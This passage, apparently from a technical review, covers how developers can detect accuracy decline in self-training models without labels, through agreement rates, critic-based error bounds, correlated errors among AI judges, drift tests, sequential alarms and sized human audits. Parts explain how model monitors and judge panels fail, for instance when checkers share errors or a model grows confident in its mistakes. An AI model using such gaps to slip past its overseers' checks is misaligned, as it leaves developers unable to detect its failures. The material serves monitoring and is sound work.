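Unusually, developers can check without labels whether the method is likely to work. If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. This happened with images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, where the best version of the estimator was off by an average of 5.5 points. On most of the datasets where the rates did fall on a line, it was off by about two points or less. The method also worked on checkpoints from a single training run, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets.

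The checkpoints behind that last result were trained with correct labels, so it may not hold in a self-training loop. A majority-vote loop pushes successive checkpoints towards the same answers, right or wrong, so their agreement would probably overstate their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that models lightly fine-tuned from one base also agreed too often on new data when they differed only in the order or selection of their training examples. Starting each model with a different random output layer fixed this. On language tasks, mixing models built on different bases also fixed it.

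Baek and colleagues do not fully explain why the two lines coincide, and they found that the lines differ for classifiers other than neural networks. Without a full explanation, it is hard to know whether the lines will still coincide under a new kind of training.

### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg wanted a limit on error instead of an estimate, so they trained a second classifier, called a critic, to make the first look as bad as possible. The critic tries to agree with the classifier on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

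Δ = disagreement on new data − disagreement on original data

If the critic's answers were all correct, Δ would be exactly the rise in the classifier's error. The true labels are not chosen to embarrass the classifier, so the critic should be able to find a Δ at least as large as the true one. On that assumption,

error on new data ≤ error on original data + Δ + an allowance for sampling

Suppose a classifier errs on 8% of the original data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the original data and 25% of the new data. Then Δ is 22 points. With 10,000 examples from each source, the sampling allowance at 95% confidence is 2.7 points, so the classifier errs on at most about 33% of the new data.

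The limit held in nearly all of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, including some where accuracy dropped by as much as 70 points. The tests included classifiers trained on pseudo-labels with *FixMatch*. However, the critic is a simple classifier that uses the original network's features. If self-training damages those features, the critic may no longer be able to disagree with the network as much as the true labels do.

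Training may not find the worst critic. Gradient methods can't optimise disagreement directly because it is a count, so researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that even perfect optimisation of the earlier substitutes can miss the largest discrepancy, which would make the limit on error too low. The flaw also affects *ODD* (2025), which gives less conservative limits when the two sets of inputs overlap. Marchant and colleagues propose a new substitute, which found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

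### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 42% across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. If models chose wrong options at random, they would agree 13% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 33% on Helm, because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the Helm questions have four. Agreement is therefore further above chance on the Hugging Face leaderboard, even though its average is lower.

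Related models shared more errors. On Hugging Face, having the same developer or the same base architecture each added about seven points to the agreement rate. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these connections. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Models with different names may not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

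Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers attract almost all models. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted models in general. The remaining agreement was around 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Attractive wrong answers probably explain much of the overlap that Kim and colleagues found, though the two studies measure agreement differently. The cause hardly matters for monitoring, because a checker misses a shared error whether it came from the question or from the models' training.

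Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors without either making a mistake. But the models also shared a real bias, as all three overestimated how often events would happen.

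### The effective number of judges

Shared errors also limit what a developer gains by adding checkers. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n²:

variance = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

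m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For three judges with ρ = 0.77, this is 3/2.54, or 1.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.77, or 1.30.

Researchers applied this formula to several panels in 2026. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel on similar tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses.

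| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, three companies' models | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, main dataset | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues, three datasets | 32 | 0.43–0.49 (implied) | 2.0–2.2 |

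Unanimous agreement among judges is much weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on many of the questions, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable interpretations. But the effective number of independent human annotators, calculated the same way, was 4.0 to 5.8 across Kohli's three datasets, so ambiguity can't fully explain the judges' shared errors.

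A panel with a larger effective number isn't always better, because the formula doesn't include accuracy. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3% of Hossain and colleagues' main test. A mixed panel of eleven models had an effective number of 3.8 but was right on only 91.5%. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. A developer with enough labels to identify the best judge may get better results by using it alone.

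Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds almost no information. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected rough numerical estimates from 15 models. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Letting copies of a model debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the error they shared almost unchanged.

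### Choosing a checker

A frozen earlier copy of the model is the easiest checker to obtain, but it measures only how much the model has changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 mole photographs, the copy would disagree with the model on exactly the 100 changed diagnoses, whether the changes were improvements or mistakes.

Another developer's model could reveal the direction of change, but the best-known models may be poor choices for checking one another. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between three of Google's Gemini models. Between leading and small open-weight models it was only 0.07. Their figures give a rough idea of what each checker would find if the model in training were wrong on 80 of 1,000 two-choice questions:

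| | Equally strong checker | Weaker checker | Ideal independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's error rate | 8% | 34% | 8% |
| Error correlation with the model | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Model's errors exposed | 32 | 44 | 74 |
| Model's errors missed | 48 | 36 | 6 |
| Disagreements where the model is right | 32 | 304 | 74 |
| Lower limit on the model's error rate | 0% | 0.8% | 6.7% |

The weaker checker finds more errors but also produces seven times as many false leads. Its low correlation is weak evidence of its quality, since a judge that answered at random would have zero correlation with every other judge. Neither real checker gives a useful lower limit. The inequality works best when the model has become much worse than its checker, so it is better at confirming a collapse than at detecting a slow decline.

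A stronger checker makes fewer errors of its own, but Gorbett and Jana found that it improved detection only on some tasks. With the reading-based method, detection tended to be better when the checker was more accurate than the model by a wider margin on trivia questions, but not on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The best results on MMLU came from pairing models of similar size from different families. In one pair tested on trivia, the models' accuracies were a point apart, and the checker did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42, while the model's own entropy reached 0.85. They didn't test checkers weaker than the model.

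The model being trained may overtake a checker that was stronger at the start. Kim and colleagues found that using a model as an answer key overstates the accuracy of weaker models and understates that of stronger ones. Once the trained model is stronger than its checker, further improvement can therefore look like decline.

Tieman and Markou's results suggest a way to compare possible checkers without labels. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. The more the responses had in common, the more space it saved. The pairs with the least in common by this measure shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the pairs with the most. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost none of the variation in shared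 errors. The relationship between the compression measure and shared errors is fairly weak, so the measure is better for making a shortlist of checkers than for choosing one.

Developers can measure the correlation between models more directly with labels. Using 400 labelled pairs of responses, Hossain and colleagues placed the correlation among GPT, Claude and Grok between 0.42 and 0.68. Developers can also use human labels to correct a model judge's verdicts, as the section on audits explains.

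### Why a change says more than a level

Suppose an outside checker diagnoses all 1,000 moles and is right on 80 of the 100 photographs where the model changed its diagnosis. In world A, where the new diagnoses are correct, the checker agrees with 80 new diagnoses and 20 old ones. It therefore disagrees with the model on 60 fewer photographs than before, a drop of 6 percentage points. In world B, where the old diagnoses were correct, disagreement rises by 6 points.

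The checker's mistakes on the other 900 photographs count equally before and after, so they don't affect this comparison, but they can make the disagreement rate differ from the model's error rate. If the checker errs on 20% of all the photographs, a disagreement rate of 30% is consistent with a model error rate anywhere from 10% to 50%.

The comparison requires the same questions and the same version of the checker each time. The developer can save the checker's answers and reuse them for every checkpoint, so the checker only has to answer each question once. Chance also affects the split, but a split of 80 to 20 would be very unlikely if half the changes were improvements.

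This method is unreliable if the checker is inaccurate on the questions where the model changed its answer. If the checker also ignores the overlap in the divisibility example, disagreement falls when the model switches from the correct answer, 60, to the wrong one, 70. The wrong answers that sharpening makes more likely may well be ones that other models also tend to give. A developer should therefore grade the checker on some of the questions where the model's answer changed, since the checker's average accuracy could be misleading.

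### How independence erodes

Two models can share errors because they learned from the same web pages, or because one learned from the other, which is called distillation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied distillation in *ErrOPD*. They trained teacher models to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs. The student models almost never made this error at first, but after training on text written by the teachers, they made it about as often as the teachers did.

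By contrast, students that wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's score for each token they chose picked up almost none of the error in the first 42 training steps. With five times as much training, three of eight runs of one student made the error at the teacher's rate. Students that already made the error in about 0.1% of their outputs picked it up within the original 42 steps. Scoring a student's own text can therefore delay the transfer of errors without preventing it. In one family of models, the inherited error didn't appear when students always chose their most likely next token, so developers should test for shared errors on randomly sampled outputs.

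A checker is therefore a poor choice if its outputs helped train the loop's starting model. Like other signals, it also becomes less useful if the developer adds it to the reward.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make models' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models as judges with GRPO, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But the study didn't repeatedly train models on their own answers. Gorbett and Jana tested fixed models, and they leave open whether one model can keep checking another as both improve.

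## Drift tests and alarms from production monitoring

Operators of deployed models also often have to judge them without labels. A bank learns whether a borrower will repay only after months or years, and a customer may take weeks to report a fraudulent card payment. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. During this period, operators usually watch for drift, a change in the distribution of the model's inputs or outputs.

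### Comparing two samples

A drift test compares a recent sample with a reference sample from a time when the model worked well. The samples can contain inputs, outputs or embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images or text.

The population stability index (PSI) is a standard measure in banking, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) still lists stability indices among the tools that credit-model monitors use. It sorts both samples into bands. If q is a band's share of the reference sample and P is its share of the recent one, then

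PSI = sum over all bands of (P − q) ln(P/q)

For example, a classifier might give each photograph of a mole a probability of being malignant:

| Probability | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| 20% to 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 50% | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives one common set of cut-offs, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual alarm level in financial services. The PSI for the moles would set off an alarm at the 0.2 level but count as a small change under the 2023 paper's cut-offs.

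Fixed cut-offs also don't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of bands and n and m are the sample sizes. That average is 0.004 with three bands and 1,000 photographs in each sample, but 0.18, close to the alarm level, with ten bands and 100 photographs in each. If a band is empty in one sample but not in the other, PSI is infinite.

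The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which needs no bands, measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares. In the example, 80% of the reference scores are below 50%, compared with 60% of the recent ones, so the gap is at least 20 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap must be about 19 points with 100 photographs in each sample, but only about 6 points with 1,000. With enough data, the test will detect changes too small to matter.

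Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole embeddings instead of single numbers. It uses a similarity function, called a kernel, that equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the average kernel similarity is 0.60 within each sample and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.20. It is close to zero when both samples come from the same distribution. An operator can estimate how large a value chance could produce by repeatedly pooling the two samples, splitting them at random and recalculating MMD².

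### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

A real shift in the data may not reduce a model's accuracy. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives the example of two well-separated classes whose proportions change from 70–30 to 30–70. Any reasonable drift test would detect this change, but a classifier that separates the classes well stays accurate. Such false alarms are expensive if they lead to retraining, a concern that *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also raises.

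In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The records shifted in later years, but the model's performance barely fell. Drift tests raised more false alarms on these records than the researchers' own method, D3M, which measures how often randomly varied versions of the model's last layer disagree with the model.

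Drift tests can also miss harmful shifts. The researchers tried several methods on three datasets where accuracy had fallen, using 50 unlabelled inputs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows how often three of the methods raised an alarm.

| Method | Heart disease records | New CIFAR-10 photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
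| Comparison of the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, MMD raised alarms less often than its nominal false-alarm rate, the rate expected when data hasn't changed. D3M did much better, though its results varied considerably between runs.

More data wouldn't help if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Solozobov simulated this with about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free measures detected every simulated change that affected the inputs but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this kind of change because they benefit from looking like ordinary customers.

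### A sequential alarm for rising error

Operators mainly want to know whether the error rate has risen by an amount that matters. If labels eventually arrive, operators can test for this directly, but they have to account for how often they test. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if they run it once. Running it ten times at even intervals as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and further tests raise it more.

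One solution is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the looks, but this is inefficient. Under one division that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, a total rate of 10% leaves only 0.06% for the tenth look. A confidence sequence is usually more efficient. It is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value simultaneously, so an operator can check it after every new label and stop whenever the result is clear.

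Podkopaev and Ramdas use one to build an alarm:

1. Grade the model on a labelled sample from before deployment, and calculate an upper bound U on its starting error.
2. Choose a tolerance, the rise in error that is small enough to ignore.
3. As labels arrive, calculate the running error, which is the average error over the whole period since deployment. Use a confidence sequence to keep a lower bound L on its true value.
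4. Raise an alarm when L > U + tolerance.

Suppose the model gets 10% of 1,000 labelled examples wrong, and the upper bound on its error rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on running error exceeds 17.5%.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one bound is wrong. If running error never exceeds starting error by more than the tolerance, and both bounds are correct, L can't exceed U + tolerance, so no alarm is raised. If there is a 5% chance that U is wrong and a 5% chance that any of the lower bounds is wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts. This holds for any kind of shift, provided that the labelled examples are independent of one another.

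The alarm can be set to ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, tolerating a performance drop of up to 10 points. Of the alterations tested, only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed performance, although people would probably find that change the easiest to ignore. In a separate test on photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced performance by more than the tolerance.

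Averaging over the whole period delays the alarm, and a longer record of good performance delays it more. Suppose error is 10% for ten weeks and then jumps to 30%. Even with no sampling uncertainty, the running average takes six more weeks to reach 17.5%. If the jump comes after 40 weeks, the average takes 24 more weeks to reach that level.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the current error rate has exceeded a limit. The method resembles betting repeatedly that the limit has been exceeded. For a limit of 10%, the monitor could start with one unit of money and multiply it by 2.8 after each wrong prediction and by 0.8 after each right one. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bets make no expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. An alarm set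 at ten units therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. If the error rate is really 30%, the alarm typically goes off after about 15 predictions.

The method adjusts the size of its bets as results come in. The alarm still takes longer when a shift comes late, because the new evidence has to outweigh the earlier good results. Using only recent results shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely.

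### Replacing labels with estimated errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm to work without labels after deployment. They trained a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error on each input. Because these estimates can be poor, the alarm uses them only to flag inputs where the error is probably large. The researchers chose the flagging threshold that caught the most large errors in labelled data from before deployment while keeping at least 80% of the flags correct.

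Suppose that 18% of inputs had large errors before deployment. The second model correctly flagged 12% of all inputs and falsely flagged 3%, for a total of 15%. If it later flags 25% of all inputs, and still falsely flags no more than 3%, then at least 22% of inputs now have large errors. The alarm allows for sampling error in this calculation and tracks the result with a confidence sequence.

Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags do not, on average, become more common than at the start. This assumption seems reasonable for many shifts, but an operator can't check it without labels. A more sensitive version compares the new minimum of 22% with the 12% that the second model correctly flagged at the start, instead of the 18% that had large errors.

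In one test, a face classifier did badly on men with blond hair, and the researchers began showing it many more images of such men. The second model, which estimated the classifier's errors, explained only 35% of their variation. The alarm still responded almost as early as one that used the true errors, while an alarm based on the average estimated error took much longer.

The results were weaker on US census data. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then monitored it on other states and years. The alarm caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The detection rate was low partly because the researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, however small. An alarm from this method is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

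A second model trained on the first model's old errors is poorly suited to a self-training loop, because the first model may start making mistakes on inputs it used to get right as it changes.

### Models that update themselves

Schirmer and colleagues adapted the method to image classifiers that keep training on unlabelled photographs. This setting is the closest match to a self-training loop in research on production monitoring. They replace the second model with the classifier's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it assigns to its most likely class. The alarm flags a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

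As mentioned earlier, they reset this threshold after each update because training can change the scale of the uncertainty. They run the new checkpoint on the same 1,000 labelled photographs and choose the threshold with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of wrong predictions the threshold flags, FP is the number of correct predictions it flags, and FN is the number of wrong predictions it misses.

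The alarm relies on an identity that holds for any threshold:

error = share flagged − share right but flagged + share wrong but not flagged

Suppose the starting model flags 22% of its predictions. If 6% of all predictions are right but flagged and 4% are wrong but not flagged, its error is 22 − 6 + 4 = 20%. The updated model later flags 35%. Only the flagged share can be measured without labels, so the alarm subtracts the original 6% to get an estimated lower bound of 29% on the error.

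This conclusion is correct if the share of predictions that are right but flagged has grown by no more than the current share that are wrong but not flagged. For example, if the first share has risen from 6% to 9% and the second is now 5%, the condition holds because 3 points is less than 5, and the true error is 31%. For the alarm, the condition only has to hold on average over all the steps so far.

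The assumption protects against false alarms but not against missed degradation. If self-training made the model confident in nearly all its mistakes, only 5% of predictions might be flagged while 40% were wrong. The assumption would easily hold, but the lower bound on error would be below zero and the alarm would stay silent.

The alarm nevertheless did well with all four ways of updating a classifier that the researchers tested in their main experiments. They set a tolerance of 5 points and limited the chance of a false alarm to 20%.

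| Photographs | True error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | Stayed within the limit | None |
| ImageNet with severe noise | Exceeded the limit | Within 25 steps |
| US school portraits from later decades | Exceeded the limit | Yes |
| Satellite images from later years | Rose but stayed within the limit | None |

At 32 photographs per step, 25 steps cover at most 800 photographs. In a run where the noise gradually increased, the label-free lower bound stayed close to one calculated with true labels. Choosing the thresholds with 100 labelled photographs instead of 1,000 caused little or no delay.

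Simpler alternatives did worse. A test that treated average uncertainty as the error rate, much as confidence-based accuracy estimates do, missed the rise in error on the school portraits for every updating method. The researchers also tried the test of Amoukou and colleagues, which missed the rise under severe noise in three of five set-ups and raised a false alarm in one run on the original photographs. They used uncertainty in place of that test's trained error estimator, so the comparison doesn't show how well the full method would have done.

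Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made a classifier collapse by training it with TENT at a very high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. They raised the alarm's tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone wouldn't trigger it. After a few steps, the classifier put every photograph in the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the predictions stayed varied and the alarm didn't go off.

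The labelled photographs probably explain much of this success. A classifier that always predicts the same one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gets almost every labelled photograph wrong. The threshold with the best F1 score then flags nearly everything, so the alarm goes off however confident the classifier is. Measuring the checkpoint's accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs would also have exposed the collapse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether uncertainty alone can reveal a collapse.

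Two other results are less encouraging. The first is the failure mentioned earlier, with methods that update only the classifier's last layer. Those methods made all predictions similarly uncertain at first, so the researchers instead measured how far each photograph's representation was from the nearest class's typical representation. The second comes from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, in which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a test where error passed the limit at step 600. The alarm never went off, while one that also used a few true labels went off at around step 760. However, their classifier didn't update itself, and Schirmer and colleagues had already found the assumption harder to satisfy for fixed models.

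### Applying the alarms to generative models

Input drift tests are of little use when a loop trains on the same prompts in every round, because the prompts' population stability index (PSI) is zero however much the model changes. A questioner–solver loop has the opposite problem. It is supposed to produce new and harder questions, so a test on its inputs may raise an alarm in every round.

Tests on outputs can catch crude failures. In the Clip-Cov run described earlier, the share of responses with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, which gives a PSI of about 7. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because training is meant to change the outputs. In the divisibility example, a shift from four matching answers in eight to six in eight gives the same PSI whether the model is converging on 60 or on 70. A developer who compares embeddings should compute them all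 with one fixed encoder, because the model's own embeddings could change even for identical text.

The sequential alarm carries over easily to generative models because it works with any score that has a fixed minimum and maximum, including right-or-wrong grades for mathematics and rubric scores for essays. Finding a label-free substitute for the score is harder. Disagreement among a model's attempts is a natural choice, but majority-vote training reduces it whether or not the answers are right. Resetting the threshold on labelled questions helps only if attempts still tend to disagree more on questions the model gets wrong.

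Comparing running error with starting error also works poorly for a self-training loop, because accuracy often rises before it falls. If error drops from 40% to 25% and then climbs to 38%, the latest checkpoint is 13 points worse than the best one, but the alarm doesn't go off because error never exceeded its starting level. A developer could instead compare new checkpoints with the best one so far. Because the best score is partly luck, they would need to grade that checkpoint again on new questions to get a fair baseline. They would also need to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm each time the baseline changes.

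Reusing the same questions also limits how much new evidence each round of grading provides. If a developer grades ten checkpoints on the same 400 questions, the 4,000 grades contain much less information than grades on 4,000 different questions, because a set that happens to be unusually easy will be easy every time. A confidence sequence that treated the grades as independent would be too narrow, and its false-alarm guarantee would no longer hold. The operator of a medical classifier gets new evidence about its error rate from new patients every week, but the developer has to draw new questions at random for each round to keep the guarantee.

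## Fresh human audits and how large they must be

New questions only help if someone can grade the answers. In an audit, people grade a small random sample of the model's current outputs. In the mole example, the model changed its diagnosis on 100 photographs, and either all the new diagnoses were right (world A) or all the old ones were (world B). Biopsies of ten randomly chosen moles from those 100 would be enough to tell which, because they would confirm all ten new diagnoses in world A and none in world B.

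Human grades add new information, but they support a precise estimate of overall accuracy only if the graded answers were picked at random. Suppose people grade 200 of 8,000 answers and find 160 of them right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how little this proves by itself. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 2%, if every ungraded answer is wrong, to 99.5%, if every one is right. If the 200 were picked at random, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, because right answers were as likely to be graded as wrong ones, regardless of how confident the model is or how much training has changed it.

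Graders shouldn't see the model's confidence, its reward, or which checkpoint produced an answer. If this information biases them towards the loop's own score, their mistakes will grow as that score rises.

### Sample sizes for detecting a decline

A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a decline of a chosen size, which statisticians call 80% power. The test is one-sided because only a decline should set off the alarm. The number of items needed is then about

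n = (1.645 s₀ + 0.842 s₁)² / d²

where d is the decline to detect, s₀ is the standard deviation of one item's contribution to the comparison if accuracy hasn't changed, and s₁ is the same quantity if accuracy has fallen by d. The constants come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 80% to 75%, d is 0.05.

| Design | s₀² | s₁² | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 2 × 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.349 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.348 | About 860 per round |
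| Known baseline | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188 | About 420 |
| Same items, both checkpoints | 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.090 | 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.088 | About 220 |

The figure of 420 applies only if the 80% baseline comes from a much larger audit. If the baseline sample is no larger than the new one, its uncertainty matters just as much, and the developer again needs 860 per round.

When both checkpoints answer the same items, neither can score higher by drawing an easier set. The table assumes that 7% of the answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. How many fewer items this requires depends on how many answers change. If 15% went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, the net decline would still be 5 points, but detecting it would take about 620 items. If the two checkpoints' results were unrelated, it would take about 860 again.

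A developer can draw 220 new questions each round and have both the old and new checkpoints answer them. If a program can compare the answers, people only have to grade the questions where the answers differ. About 20 of the 220 answers would change between right and wrong, and some others might change from one wrong answer to another. The formula is rough when so few answers change, so a somewhat larger sample would be safer.

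Audits of a few hundred items can catch a collapse but not a slow decline. In the fifteen-round run described earlier, accuracy fell from 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15. Separate samples of about 140 answers from each of those rounds would detect that drop. Detecting the smaller drop to 38.3% in round 8 would take about 1,350 answers per round, and detecting a drop from 80% to 79% would take about 20,000.

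Average accuracy also says little about errors that are rare but serious, such as a dangerous dose in medical advice. If an audit of n random outputs finds no such error, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three. It comes from finding the error rate p at which a sample would contain no errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

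Finding no errors in 300 outputs rules out error rates above 1%, but a single error raises that limit to about 1.6%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs with no errors.

### Correcting for graders' mistakes

These calculations assume that the grades are right. If graders accept a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, and the model's true accuracy is θ, then Choi and colleagues give the share of answers they accept as

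r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

If graders accept 95% of correct answers (s) and 10% of wrong ones (α), they would accept 78% of all answers when accuracy is 80%, and 73.75% when it is 75%. The acceptance rate would therefore fall by only 4.25 points when accuracy falls by 5, and detecting the decline against a known baseline would take about 610 grades instead of the 420 needed with error-free grading.

Solving for θ gives the correction:

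θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

This turns 73.75% back into 75%. To estimate s and α, the developer needs a more reliable process, such as a panel of experts, to regrade some of the answers. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers regraded, uncertainty about s and α would give the corrected accuracy a standard error of about 2 points, no matter how many outputs the audit covered. This uncertainty matters less when comparing checkpoints, because the change in accuracy is the change in r divided by s − α. A moderate error in s − α would change the apparent size of a decline but not its direction.

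### Using confidence to choose what to audit

Self-training tends to increase a model's confidence in its errors, so auditing only low-confidence answers could miss them. Stratified sampling is safer. The developer groups the outputs by confidence, audits a random sample from each group, and weights each group's accuracy by its share of all outputs.

For example, a model might give 9,000 confident answers, of which 85% are right, and 1,000 doubtful ones, of which 35% are right. Its overall accuracy is 80%. Auditing 100 answers from each group and pooling the results would give about 60%, whereas weighting each group's result by the group's size would give about 80%. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated because they only define the groups.

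The standard error also depends on how the developer divides the labels among the groups. In this example, 200 labels give a standard error of 3.2 points if the developer splits them equally between the two groups, 2.8 points with plain random sampling, and 2.6 points if the developer splits them in proportion to the groups' sizes.

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated audits. They took models' answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and revealed the answer key only for sampled questions, repeating each audit 5,000 times. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimating it was 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size. The best possible allocation, which requires knowing in advance how much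 correctness varies within each group, reduced the error only to 2.41 points.

A plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points by the usual formula. Grouping by confidence therefore reduced the number of labels needed by roughly a fifth, while dividing the labels equally among the groups was worse than not grouping at all. The saving would probably shrink in a self-training loop, because the model would eventually be confident in nearly everything and most outputs would fall into one group. The audit would then be close to plain random sampling, which is less efficient but still valid.

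Grouping can help more when errors cluster. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, audited 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, grouped by submitted species label and camera station. Their method sent experts more often to large groups with uncertain labels. It estimated the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points after a median of 603 reviews. An older method that also lets auditors stop at any time needed 4,021 reviews, and the usual formula for a random sample gives 1,481. The developer of a self-training loop could similarly group outputs by topic, if errors cluster by topic.

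### Prediction-powered inference

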